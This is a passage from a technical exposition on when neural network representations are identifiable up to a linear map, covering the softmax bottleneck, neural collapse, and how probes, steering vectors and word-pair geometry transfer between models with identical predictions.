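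GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average coordinate before normalising and adds a learned bias after the gain. The normalised vectors therefore lie in a (d − 1)-dimensional subspace, where the same argument works. Sufficiently varied representations rule out the additional shift that the bias would normally permit, because shifting a sphere moves its centre.

Finlayson and colleagues used this geometry to recover the parameters of an output layer. They took a language model with one million parameters and width 64, collected its log-probabilities for many texts, and fitted an ellipsoid to them. The fit closely recovered the output layer's stretching factors, its bias and the directions of the ellipsoid's axes. It cannot recover Q, the rotation applied to the sphere before the stretching, because rotating a sphere leaves it unchanged. The number of outputs needed grows with d²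 and the computing time with d⁶, so they consider the method infeasible for production models.

### Shared encoders and tied embeddings

In some contrastive models a single network encodes both x and y, so f = g. Roeder and colleagues include one such model, a method for learning similarity between images. Sharing the encoder restricts A even when the representations can have any length. The theorem gives both f′(x) = A f(x) and f′(x) = A⁻ᵀf(x) + c. Subtracting each equation at one input from the same equation at another removes c, so A and A⁻ᵀ act identically on every difference between representations. These differences span the space, so A = A⁻ᵀ, which again makes A a rotation or reflection.

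Weight tying, in which a language model uses the same table for input and output tokens, is a weaker kind of sharing. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) includes Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 in its list of tied models, and DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 in its list of untied ones. The theorem does not constrain the input vectors of an untied model, since later layers could compensate for a change in them. When the weights are tied, the input vectors are the unembeddings, so the rule g′(y) = A⁻ᵀg(y) + c also applies to them.

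Tying the input and output embeddings does not by itself force A to be a rotation. If A⁻ᵀ changes the shared table, the rest of the network can in principle undo the change in its first layers and apply A in its last, though a particular transformer may not be flexible enough to do so.

*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) finds that when a model uses the same embedding table for input and output, the table develops mainly as an output table. Most of its updates early in training come from the output layer, and it ends up closer to the output tables of untied models than to their input tables.

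The theorem does not cover the design in *onóna* (2026), which uses two tied tables, computes a softmax with each and averages the two distributions with a weight that depends on the current token. The logarithm of this average is not linear in the representation, so the log-odds no longer give linear equations.

### Conditional energy-based models

At about the same time as Roeder and colleagues, Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020), in *ICE-BeeM*, proved a similar result for models that predict in the opposite direction. Given a condition y, such as a class label, their model assigns a probability density to each possible x, such as an image:

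p(x | y) = exp(−f(x)·g(y)) / Z(y), where Z(y) is the integral of the numerator over all x.

The quantity f(x)·g(y) is the energy, and a low energy means that x fits y well. The normaliser Z now depends on y, so subtracting the equation for a reference y₀ does not remove it. The leftover terms do not depend on x, however, and they act like output biases. The conclusion is therefore an affine relation, f′(x) = A f(x) + t. Bayes' rule makes the connection explicit:

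log p(y | x) = −f(x)·g(y) + log p(y) − log Z(y) + a term that depends only on x.

Every such model thus contains a classifier whose output bias is log p(y) − log Z(y).

Like Roeder and colleagues, Khemakhem and colleagues assume diverse outputs, which here are the values of y. In place of diverse inputs, they assume that f is differentiable and that its Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives, has full rank. Differentiating f′(x) = A f(x) + t shows that the Jacobian of f′ is A times the Jacobian of f, so the rank of A is at least the rank of the Jacobian of f′. This assumption requires x to be continuous, which excludes text.

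They also prove a stronger result under stronger assumptions. If f's outputs have only non-negative coordinates and fill the region of non-negative vectors, A can only reorder and rescale the coordinates, because any other matrix would map some vectors outside the region or leave part of it empty. The same argument would apply to a classifier whose last hidden layer is non-negative, but a trained classifier's representations are not guaranteed to fill the region.

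### Generative models outside the family

A variational autoencoder generates an image by drawing a hidden vector z from a fixed distribution, usually a standard Gaussian, and passing it through a decoder network. An encoder network estimates z from an image, and people use this estimate as the representation. Training fits only the probability of the images and involves no output y, so there are no log-odds to solve for.

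*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) shows that rotating z, as in factor analysis, need not change the data a model generates, because the decoder can undo the rotation. Linear identifiability allows for rotations, since they are linear, but some nonlinear changes can also leave the generated data the same. In two dimensions, for example, turning each point about the origin by an angle equal to its distance from the origin twists straight lines into spirals but leaves the Gaussian distribution of z unchanged. Two models could therefore generate the same images from representations that no matrix relates.

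The same paper restores identifiability by letting the distribution of z depend on an observed variable, such as a class label or time. The logarithm of that distribution contains an inner product between functions of z and functions of the observed variable. Comparing different values of the observed variable gives linear equations again.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. A typical network estimates the noise in every pixel, and the optimal estimate is the average noise given the noisy image. Two optimal networks therefore agree on a vector of numbers instead of a set of probabilities. This agreement could still determine the last hidden layer up to a linear map if the output had at least as many independent numbers as the layer. But in the usual convolutional designs, the last layer reduces a hundred or more features per pixel to three or four output values, which are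 far too few to determine those features. Researchers also usually extract features from deeper inside the network, and determining the last hidden layer would not determine those.

*Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) gets around this by training a separate encoder on the features of a frozen diffusion model, using side information such as the order of video frames. Its identifiability theorem applies to the new encoder's output and assumes that the diffusion features preserve all the information about the underlying state.

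## The diversity condition and the softmax bottleneck

The theorem guarantees linear equivalence only for a model that meets the diversity condition, meaning that its predictions depend on all d dimensions of its representation. Language models usually have enough outputs for this, but many image classifiers do not. The rank of a model's log-odds determines whether it meets the condition. Rank also determines whether a model of width d can express the true probabilities.

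### A condition on rank

The proof of the theorem showed that the diversity condition depends only on a model's predictions and its width d. The log-odds of every output y against a reference output y₀ form a table with a row for every input x and a column for every y. Each cell is an inner product of two vectors of length d, so the table's rank, the largest number of linearly independent rows, is at most d. A model meets the diversity condition exactly when the rank equals d.

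Suppose the differences do not span the space. Then some direction u is perpendicular to all of them, and we can replace f(x) by

f′(x) = f(x) + h(x)u

for any function h, however irregular, without changing a single probability. Take a classifier with d = 2 and unembeddings (1, 0) for "cat" and (−1, 0) for "dog", so that the second coordinate never affects the prediction:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Probability of "cat" in both |
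|---|---|---|---|
| Photo 1 | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 4) | 73% |
| Photo 2 | (1, 0) | (1, −4) | 88% |
| Photo 3 | (1.5, 0) | (1.5, 4) | 95% |

Photo 2 lies midway between the other two photos in network 1 but not in network 2. Linear maps preserve midpoints, so none can turn the first network's representation into the second's. Deleting the second coordinate is a linear map from the second representation to the first, but it is not invertible.

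If the representations instead fail to span the space, the unembeddings can change along the missing directions without affecting the output distribution. A final LayerNorm without its learned bias causes this, because it confines the representations to d − 1 dimensions. But a linear map still relates the representations of two distribution-equivalent networks that both have such a layer, if each has diverse outputs.

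Roeder and colleagues consider the condition mild when there are at least d + 1 outputs, because randomly initialised unembeddings have linearly dependent differences with probability zero. This argument rules out exact dependence, but the differences could still become nearly dependent during training. It also does not apply to a classifier with fewer than d + 1 classes.

### Ten classes and 512 dimensions

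ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has a final representation of 512 numbers. If we train it to sort pictures into ten classes, its unembeddings have only nine independent differences. The predictions can therefore determine at most nine directions of the representation, which leaves at least 503 free. Two networks could make identical predictions even if one used the free directions to record the brightness of the picture and the other used them for the texture of the background.

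| Classes | Width d | Directions that predictions can determine | Free directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 512 | at most 9 | at least 503 |
| 100 | 512 | at most 99 | at least 413 |
| 1,000 | 2,048 | at most 999 | at least 1,049 |
| 1,000 | 512 | up to all 512 | possibly none |

Training gives a network little reason to use these directions. The gradient of the loss −log p(y | x) with respect to f(x) is

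Σ p(y′ | x) (g(y′) − g(y)), where the sum runs over all outputs y′.

The gradient of the loss with respect to a representation is a weighted sum of differences between unembeddings, so it has no component along a free direction. Any variation along such a direction is left over from the random initial weights or is a side effect of other weight changes.

### Neural collapse

With long training, the variation along the free directions may disappear. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) found that when training continues after a classifier labels every training image correctly, the representations of all training images in a class converge to one point, the class mean. The class means also move as far apart as possible, and each class's output weights align with its mean (*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*,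 2026).

The class means approach a simplex equiangular tight frame, in which the vectors from the overall mean to the class means all have the same length and every pair forms the same angle. For ten classes, this angle is about 96 degrees (its cosine is −1/9). The ten vectors add up to zero, so they span only nine dimensions, and the differences between the output weights span the same nine. In a fully collapsed network, the representations don't vary along the other 503 dimensions.

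Two fully collapsed networks would therefore agree very closely on their training images. Their representations form the same regular figure, so a rotation or reflection, combined with scaling and a shift, maps one network's representations to the other's. But this agreement isn't very informative, because it follows from the networks assigning the same labels. Each network has only ten different representations for all the training images, one per label, and an affine map can send any ten points in general position to any other ten, even if they don't form a regular figure.

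In practice, the collapse is a matter of degree. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) reports that it starts before a network reaches perfect training accuracy and then increases gradually. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that a ResNet-18 trained on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10 does not collapse in the same way on test images. In several settings, more collapse on the training images coincided with worse performance on test images. Neural collapse could explain why two classifiers agree on their training images, but it doesn't explain agreement on new images.

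### Agreement without the diversity condition

Marconato and colleagues prove a weaker form of linear equivalence that does not need the diversity condition. Let F be the space that the representations span, and G the space that the differences between unembeddings span. Projecting G perpendicularly onto F gives a subspace M, and projecting F onto G gives a subspace N of the same dimension. The log-odds depend only on the part of f(x) in M and the part of the difference in N:

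f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = P_M f(x) · P_N (g(y) − g(y₀)),

where P_M and P_N are the projections onto the two subspaces. For example, suppose d = 3, the representations vary only in coordinates 1 and 2, and the differences only in coordinates 1 and 3. Then M and N both consist of coordinate 1 alone, and the network could change coordinate 2 of its representations without affecting its predictions.

They prove that two models are distribution-equivalent exactly when they are "extended-linearly equivalent". This means that an invertible linear map relates the M parts of the two models' representations, and a matching map relates the N parts of their unembedding differences so that the inner products stay the same. Nothing restricts the part of a representation outside M.

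Marconato and colleagues call the dimension of M the model's effective complexity. It equals the rank r of the log-odds table. The linear relation holds for the same reason as in the original theorem, with r in place of d. If we write a table of rank r as the product of a matrix with r columns and a matrix with r rows, the two factors are unique up to an invertible r × r matrix.

For the ten-class classifier, if the representations span all 512 dimensions, M and N are both the nine-dimensional span of the differences between output weights. To compare two such classifiers, we can therefore first project each representation onto the span of its own network's weight differences. The theorem then guarantees a linear relation between the projections for all images on which the predictions agree, including new ones. It does not guarantee a linear relation between the full 512-dimensional representations.

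### Models of different widths

The two smallest versions of GPT-2 have widths of 768 and 1,024. If both meet the diversity condition, their log-odds tables have ranks 768 and 1,024. Two models that make the same predictions have the same log-odds table, and therefore the same rank, so these two cannot be distribution-equivalent. The same argument applies to any two models of different widths that both meet the condition.

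Marconato and colleagues' theorem allows models of different widths, but it implies that equivalent models have the same effective complexity. A model of width 1,024 can exactly match one of width 768 only if at least 256 of its dimensions do not affect its predictions.

The predictions could still differ very little. The singular values of a table measure the sizes of its independent components, and the best lower-rank approximation by squared error keeps the largest components and drops the rest. If the larger model's 256 smallest components are tiny, a smaller model can closely approximate its log-odds. The exact theorem does not cover these two models, so any claim that their representations match must rely on approximate agreement.

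Differences in width also make comparisons between small and large models asymmetric. The outputs of a linear map from 768 numbers span at most 768 dimensions, so the map cannot reproduce a representation that spans 1,024. A map from the larger representation to the smaller one does not have this limit. A researcher who fits only that map may therefore find a good match even though the larger model represents much that the smaller one does not.

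### The softmax bottleneck

Limited width can also prevent a model from matching the data. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) derives this limit from the formula for each log-probability, f(x)·g(y) − log Z(x), where Z(x) is the softmax's denominator. The log-probabilities form a table with a row for each context x and a column for each token y. The inner products have rank at most d, the model's width, and log Z(x) adds at most 1 because it is constant along each row, so the whole table has rank at most d + 1. If the true log-probabilities have a higher rank, the model must give wrong probabilities in at least one context, however powerful its earlier layers are.

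Log-odds give a sharper condition, because subtracting the column for y₀ removes log Z(x). A model with flexible enough earlier layers can match the true probabilities if and only if d is at least r, the rank of the matrix of true log-odds. This is equivalent to the exact condition that Yang and colleagues prove.

The relation between d and r therefore determines what two models at the population optimum have in common:

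| Width | Can the model match the true probabilities? | How two optimal models are related |
|---|---|---|
| d < r | no | linearly equivalent if they make the same predictions and use all d dimensions |
| d = r | yes | linearly equivalent |
| d > r | yes | linearly equivalent only on r-dimensional subspaces |

A model can match the true distribution and also meet the diversity condition only when its width is exactly r. Nobody chooses a language model's width this way, and r is unknown for real text. Marconato and colleagues add that there may be no finite width large enough to express the true distribution.

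When d is less than r, the original theorem still applies if there is a single best approximation, since all optimal models then make the same predictions. But there may be several. Suppose there are three equally common contexts and three tokens. Each context has a different most likely token, which follows 80% of the time, and the other two each follow 10% of the time. The true log-odds have rank 2. A model of width 2 can match them by placing the tokens at the corners of a triangle.

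A model of width 1 has to place the tokens on a line. The logit is then the token's position times a single number, so the token in the middle can never be the most likely one. The best such model places the tokens at 1, 0 and −1 and represents the contexts as about 1.34, 0 and −1.34:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1 | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| Context 2 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
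| Context 3 | 5% | 20% | 75% |

A model with token 1 in the middle instead of token 2 has the same loss, and it represents the contexts as 0, 1.34 and −1.34. The two models make different predictions. No linear map relates their representations, because a linear map in one dimension is multiplication by a number, which cannot turn 0 into 1.34. Two training runs could therefore both reach the lowest possible loss and still learn representations that are not linearly equivalent.

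### How much rank does text need?

Yang and colleagues hypothesised that natural language has log-probabilities of very high rank. One of their arguments was that if the rank were low, every meaning would be a weighted combination of a few hundred basic patterns, yet linguists know of no such set. They also built a model that averages the outputs of several softmaxes, so neither the rank limit nor the identifiability theorem applies to it.

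They tested both designs on Penn Treebank, a small corpus with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The ordinary softmax model had width 400, and its log-probabilities had rank 400. The rank of its log-odds was therefore 399 or 400, so the model either met the diversity condition or missed it by one dimension. The log-probabilities of the mixture of 15 softmaxes had rank 9,981. Test perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 58.6 to 56.0 as the number of softmaxes rose from 3 to 15.

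This supports the hypothesis only weakly, because adding softmaxes changes more than the rank, and the reported rank includes every component larger than the computer's rounding error, no matter how little it affects the predictions.

In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) tested how many dimensions matter. They froze several pretrained language models, replaced each model's output layer with one of limited rank, and trained the new layer on about 150 million tokens. Performance dropped noticeably once the rank fell below about 1,000, whatever the size of the model. For a Pythia model with a billion parameters, performance stayed acceptable even at ranks too low to approximate its original output layer well. Many directions that are determined under the exact theorem may therefore affect the predictions only slightly, which would make them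 hard to recover from imperfectly trained models.

They also estimated the rank of text directly. They counted which tokens followed each sequence of four tokens in three datasets, then approximated the resulting table of probabilities with tables of lower rank. The error halved at a rank of 1,000 to 2,000 but became negligible only at 10,000 to 15,000. These figures are for the rank of probabilities, so they do not directly measure the softmax bottleneck, which limits the rank of log-probabilities. The two ranks can differ greatly. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) observes that the logits of modern language models have much more structure than their raw probabilities.

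Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, measured the limit on logits more directly. He took about 84,000 pieces of text from the training data of the Pythia models and counted how often each token followed each piece. He then fitted a table of logits to these frequencies, limiting its rank to 2,560, the width of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The representation of each text was otherwise unconstrained. The fitted table matched the frequencies much more closely than any trained Pythia model did, including the largest, which has 12 billion parameters. Rank was therefore not the main reason for the models' errors on these texts.

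The result may not hold for text in general. Pythia made about 300 billion predictions during training, and Izzo leaves open whether the low-rank fit would remain good with many more texts. A table with more rows could need a higher rank.

Izzo also compared models with the same architecture and training corpus but different random initial weights and data order. For models with 70 million parameters, the average difference in predictions between two runs was greater than the average difference between a model and the observed frequencies. For the two larger sizes he tested, the difference between runs was the smaller one. Separate runs do not reach exactly the same predictions, but we can't determine from this comparison whether that is because several best approximations exist or because training stopped before reaching an optimum.

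### Training through a narrow output layer

*Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that a model with only two-dimensional representations can still give the most likely token its correct probability, to any desired precision, whatever the vocabulary size. For example, if the tokens are placed around a circle, a representation that points towards one token gives it the highest logit, and making the representation longer raises that token's probability. The limit on rank affects how the model divides the remaining probability among the other tokens.

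Godey and Artzi argue that a narrow output layer causes trouble mainly during training. They trained eight language models of about two billion parameters on 11 billion tokens. The models had the same transformer of width 4,096, but their output layers had ranks from 32 to 4,096. The model with the highest rank reached the final loss of the rank-32 model after only 700 million tokens. The improvement continued up to the highest rank.

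This experiment changes both what the output layer can express and what the rest of the network can learn through it. To separate the two, they invented a language in which every text repeats a single symbol, which two dimensions are enough to express. A model of width 576 learned the language when it had few symbols, but with 131,072 symbols the model failed at every learning rate they tried. So training may not find an optimum even when the model can express it.

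Their explanation is that the output layer blocks most of the training signal. In GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3, 95% to 99% of the size of the gradient at the logits was lost before it reached the representation. But the lost part is perpendicular to every change in the logits that a change in f(x) could produce, so changing the representation could not have moved the logits in that direction anyway.

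Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, tested the explanation by reducing only the rank of the gradient sent back into the transformer, leaving the logits and the updates to the output layer unchanged. He concludes that his experiments do not establish that the ordinary loss of gradient is harmful, and notes that the part of the gradient that never reaches the representation still trains the output layer. There is good evidence that low-rank models learn more slowly, but the cause is still disputed.

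Small models may also lose effective dimensions late in training. Godey and colleagues found that Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters began to get worse on their own training data late in training. The singular values of their output layers had been growing more equal, but at about the same time one abruptly became much larger than the rest. Such a layer can still have full rank and meet the diversity condition, but its relatively small singular values magnify errors in recovering the representation from the log-odds. Godey and colleagues caution that they could study this process only in the Pythia family.

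### Rank over longer continuations

The measurements so far concern the next token. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) asked whether the matrix of logits also has low rank for longer continuations. Each row of their matrix is a history, the beginning of a text, and each column is a pair of a possible future and a token. Each entry is that token's logit after the history followed by the future, minus the average logit over the vocabulary.

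The softmax bottleneck does not force this table to have low rank. It limits the rank when each combined text has its own row, but here the futures are spread across the columns, so a table with 10,000 histories could have rank 10,000 whatever the model's width. Golowich and colleagues used up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, and kept the 50 most likely tokens for each future. They tested five models with one to seven billion parameters, including Mamba, which is not a transformer. They ran the tests on encyclopaedia articles and repeated some on scientific papers, code, mathematics and web text.

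The singular values fell roughly as a power law, with the i-th proportional to i^(−α). For most tables, α was slightly above 1/2 (0.536 for OLMo-7b). The sum of the squared singular values stays bounded as the table grows only if α is greater than 1/2, in which case a fixed rank achieves a given relative error for a table of any size. For an untrained copy of OLMo-1b, α was 0.374, so the low-rank structure came from training and not from the architecture alone.

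However, an exponent so close to 1/2 is weak evidence of low rank. The bound on the relative error shrinks in proportion to r^(1/2 − α), where r is now the rank of the approximation. With α = 0.536, halving the bound would require a rank more than 200 million times as high. Golowich and colleagues found stronger evidence in the models' predictions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between each model's probabilities and those of its low-rank approximations also fell as a power law in the rank, and the pattern stayed much the same when they enlarged the table.

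If the table had an exact low rank, each history h would have a low-dimensional vector φ(h) whose inner products with the continuations' vectors would give their logits. This is an inner-product model with whole continuations in place of single tokens, so the proof of linear identifiability would also apply to φ(h). Two models with the same table would then have linearly related history vectors.

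Golowich and colleagues also compared tables from different models by computing the column space of each table's best low-rank approximation. Two of these spaces are identical if and only if an invertible linear map relates the two models' vectors for the histories. The spaces overlapped substantially for various pairs of models, even though the models had been trained separately and did not make identical predictions.

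## Linear properties shared by all equivalent language models

Researchers often find linear structure in the representations of language models. For example, a weighted sum of the coordinates may show whether a text is in English, or the vector from "easy" to "easiest" may be parallel to the vector from "lucky" to "luckiest". The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models encode concepts as directions in this way. We can use the identifiability theorem to determine which of these properties must hold in every model with the same predictions.

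If two distribution-equivalent models have the same width and meet the diversity condition, then f′(x) = A f(x) and g′(y) = A⁻ᵀ g(y) + c.

### Probes and steering directions

A linear probe is a classifier that scores each representation as w·f(x) + b. Like the earlier test for French sentences, it gives the same scores on the second model if its weights are changed to A⁻ᵀw, because w·f(x) = (A⁻ᵀw)·f′(x). A steering direction v is a vector added to a representation to change the output, for example from English to French. The matching direction in the second model is Av, since A(f(x) + v) = f′(x) + Av. Adding v in the first model changes each log-odds by the same amount as adding Av in the second.

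Probe weights and steering directions are both lists of d numbers, but they change in different ways. In the earlier example with three outputs, A has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The probe weights (1, 0) in Model 1 become (1, −1) in Model 2, while the steering direction (1, 0) stays the same. Suppose a researcher trains the probe and then steers each model by adding the probe's weights to the representation:

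| | Change in the logit of y₀ | Change for y₁ | Change for y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, adding the probe weights (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 2, adding the probe weights (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Model 2, adding the steering direction (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The same recipe favours y₁ in both models, but in Model 2 it also suppresses y₂.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) proves that no nonzero rule turns probe weights w into steering directions v consistently for every A. For example, the rule might multiply w by a fixed matrix B. If A doubles every representation, it halves w and doubles v, so B(w/2) would have to equal 2Bw for every w, which is true only if B is zero. Researchers nevertheless use probe weights as steering vectors and measure the cosine similarity between probe weights and steering vectors.

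How we estimate a direction matters too. If we subtract the average representation of one group of texts from that of another and get v in the first model, we get Av in the second, as we should for a steering direction. If we train a probe w with a penalty on its length, the probes from the two models do not correspond exactly, because A changes the lengths being penalized.

| Finding in one model | In an equivalent model |
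|---|---|
| A linear probe separates two groups of texts | Holds, with weights A⁻ᵀw |
| Adding v changes the predictions in a certain way | Holds, with Av in place of v |
| Two steering directions are parallel, and one is twice as long as the other | Holds |
| The representations of the weekdays lie on a circle | They lie on an ellipse |
| Two directions are perpendicular, or one vector has length 5 | May fail |
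| The direction of greatest variance tracks sentiment | May fail |
| Coordinate 17 tracks sentiment | May fail |

The last row is compatible with evidence that single neurons in inner layers are meaningful. For example, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders, a common tool for decomposing that computation. Each inner neuron passes through its own nonlinear function, so later layers cannot in general undo an arbitrary mixing of neurons. The linear output layer can undo such mixing in the final representation because it receives that representation directly.

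If A must be a rotation or reflection, as it must for CLIP, whose vectors have fixed length, then A⁻ᵀ = A. Probes and steering directions therefore change in the same way, and the lengths and angles in the table are also preserved.

Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a particular model are facts about that model, whatever happens in others. But they argue that such a fact describes a single training run until someone shows that it recurs across runs. They also give an example in which the choice of coordinates has practical effects. KeyDiff saves memory in transformers by discarding some of the "key" vectors that the attention layers store, choosing them by the cosines between keys. Two settings of the query and key weights can compute the same function and still lead KeyDiff to discard different tokens.

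### Parallel word pairs

Marconato and colleagues show that parallelism between word pairs amounts to a statement about predictions. The log-odds of y₁ against y₀ are f(x)·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)). Suppose the differences for two pairs are parallel:

g(y₁) − g(y₀) = β (g(y₃) − g(y₂)), with β ≠ 0.

Then, for every text, the log-odds of y₁ against y₀ are β times the log-odds of y₃ against y₂. Conversely, if the log-odds have this fixed ratio for every text, the vector

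(g(y₁) − g(y₀)) − β (g(y₃) − g(y₂))

has a zero inner product with every representation. The representations span the space, so the vector is zero and the differences are parallel. Two models with the same predictions therefore have the same parallel pairs, with the same β.

In the following example, A is the same matrix as before:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| g(easy) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
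| g(easiest) | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| g(lucky) | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |
| g(luckiest) | (1, −1) | (1, −2) |
| g(easiest) − g(easy) | (2, 0) | (2, −2) |
| g(luckiest) − g(lucky) | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| g(easy) − g(lucky) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| f("Of all the exams, this was the") | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
| f("The exam was very") | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |

After the first text, both models give log-odds of 4 for "easiest" against "easy" and 2 for "luckiest" against "lucky". After the second text, the log-odds are −2 and −1. The ratio is 2 both times, and in each model the step from "easy" to "easiest" is twice the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". The step from "easy" to "easiest" is perpendicular to the step from "lucky" to "easy" in Model 1, but in Model 2 the cosine between them is −0.71.

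For real word pairs, the differences between unembeddings are only roughly parallel, and an equivalent model need not preserve rough parallelism. For example, the differences (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) have a cosine of 0.995. If we multiply the second coordinate of every unembedding by 100 and divide that of every representation by 100, we get an equivalent model in which the differences are (1, 0) and (1, 10), with a cosine of 0.10. To expect similar cosines in two trained models, we need some reason to think that training does not lead to such an extreme A.

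### All models or none

The main theorem of Marconato and colleagues concerns relations that a linear map can compute. Let s be a text, such as "All roads lead to Rome", and let q be a query that follows it, such as "Is the text written in English?" Write sq for the two together. A model represents the query linearly if a single matrix R and a single vector r satisfy

f(sq) = R f(s) + r for every text s.

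The equation need only hold in the directions that matter for the answer. They form a subspace Γ, which for a yes-or-no question can be the line along γ = g(yes) − g(no). Taking the inner product with γ gives the log-odds of "yes" against "no":

γ·f(sq) = (Rᵀγ)·f(s) + γ·r.

The right-hand side is a linear probe with weights Rᵀγ and bias γ·r. Applied to the representation of the text alone, it gives the same answer the model would give after reading the question. The linear relation therefore implies that such a probe exists.

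Now consider an equivalent model. If the relation holds in all directions, then

f′(sq) = A f(sq) = A R f(s) + A r = (A R A⁻¹) f′(s) + A r.

The second model therefore also represents the query linearly, with ARA⁻¹ in place of R. For a smaller subspace Γ, the same calculation works if we replace each vector γ in Γ with A⁻ᵀγ. The same argument applies with the two models swapped, so if one of the equivalent models has the property, they all do.

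The proof of the identifiability theorem showed that f(s) is a linear function of the log-odds of the next token after s. A model therefore represents the query linearly exactly when the log-odds of its answers are a linear function, plus a constant, of the log-odds of the next token after s, before the question is added. This condition depends only on the model's predictions, so if one model satisfies it, every model with the same predictions does too.

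The theorem also covers models that fail the diversity condition or have different widths, for which a linear map relates only the parts of the representations in the subspaces M. For these models, the directions in Γ must lie in N, the matching subspace for unembeddings, and the directions of f(s) that R uses to compute the answer must lie in M. These conditions allow the proof to replace each representation with its part in M. The proof then substitutes the linear map between the two models' M parts and projects the result back to find the second model's R.

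Without the second condition, the property can fail to carry over. For example, a probe for brightness might work on only one of the two ten-class image classifiers described earlier.

Marconato and colleagues also define a form of steering in which adding a vector v to f(s) changes the answer to one query but not to certain others. The vector must be perpendicular to every direction that R uses for the other queries, and not perpendicular to at least one direction that R uses for the first. Such a v exists unless the span of the other queries' directions contains all of the first query's directions. Their stated condition uses the union of the other queries' subspaces instead of the span, which is too weak. For example, if two queries depend on the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a third on (1, 1), the union does not contain (1, 1), but only the zero vector leaves the first two answers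 unchanged.

The definition also describes the output of the linear map, not the effect of editing a running model. Later tokens in a transformer do not use the final vectors of earlier ones, so adding v to f(s) would not change the model's answer to a question that comes after s.

Parallelism is less robust than these relational properties when the diversity condition fails, because only the parts of the differences that lie in N must stay parallel. Yet researchers regularly see parallel word pairs in plots of the directions in which the vectors vary most. Marconato and colleagues point out that large differences outside M and N would dominate such plots and hide the parallel pairs, so these differences must be small in practice. They suggest that the models may happen to meet the diversity condition, or that the architecture and training algorithm may make some equivalent models more likely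 than others.

### Choosing an inner product

The predictions don't determine many of the angles between concepts, so anyone comparing concepts by angle must choose an inner product. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, base the choice on meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. For example, a word's language and the gender it refers to are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They define a causal inner product as one that makes the directions of causally separable concepts perpendicular.

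The poster *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Geometry of LLMs* estimates a concept's direction by averaging the differences between the unembeddings of many word pairs, such as "king" and "queen", and then scaling the average to length 1.

To compute the inner product, they use

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ C⁻¹ v,

where C is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings, with every token in the vocabulary counted once. This formula depends on an assumption. If we draw a token at random and take the inner products of its unembedding with the steering directions of two causally separable concepts, the two results should be statistically independent.

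This inner product is the same in all equivalent models. The covariance matrix in the second model is A⁻ᵀCA⁻¹, and its inverse is AC⁻¹Aᵀ. Two differences between unembeddings, u and v, become A⁻ᵀu and A⁻ᵀv, so the factors of A cancel and the inner product is still uᵀC⁻¹v. The vector C⁻¹u becomes AC⁻¹u, which is how a steering direction should change. Multiplying by C⁻¹ therefore turns probe weights into steering directions consistently across equivalent models. This does not contradict the proof by Yao and colleagues, because that proof rules out a fixed rule, whereas C differs from model to model.

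In the example with four words, the ordinary cosine between the steps from "easy" to "easiest" and from "lucky" to "easy" was 0 in Model 1 and −0.71 in Model 2. The cosine computed with C⁻¹ is −0.30 in both. Degree and choice of adjective are causally separable, so this cosine should be 0. It isn't, because "luckiest" lies only half as far from "lucky" as "easiest" does from "easy", which violates the assumption of independence. If g(luckiest) were (2, −1) in Model 1, the assumption would hold and the cosine would be 0 in both models.

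Equivalent models also agree on other inner products, so their agreement is not enough to justify this one. For example, weighting each token by its frequency would give a different covariance matrix, and all equivalent models would agree on the resulting inner product. Making concepts perpendicular also does not determine the lengths of their directions. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the causal inner product as a change to coordinates in which the ordinary inner product applies, and notes that the predictions stay the same whatever invertible matrix we choose. We therefore cannot use the predictions to show that one choice is correct.

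Another option for models that end in RMSNorm is to use the angles between representations just before the gain. As shown earlier, a model's predictions determine these angles if its representations are varied enough. The angles do not depend on a list of concepts or a weighting of the vocabulary, but they may not match human judgements about meaning.

In a later paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park and others extended the approach to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal". They represented each concept as a vector and each set of categories as a polytope, a shape with flat sides and a corner for each category. They tested the predicted geometry on Gemma and LLaMA-3 using more than 900 related concepts from the lexical database WordNet.

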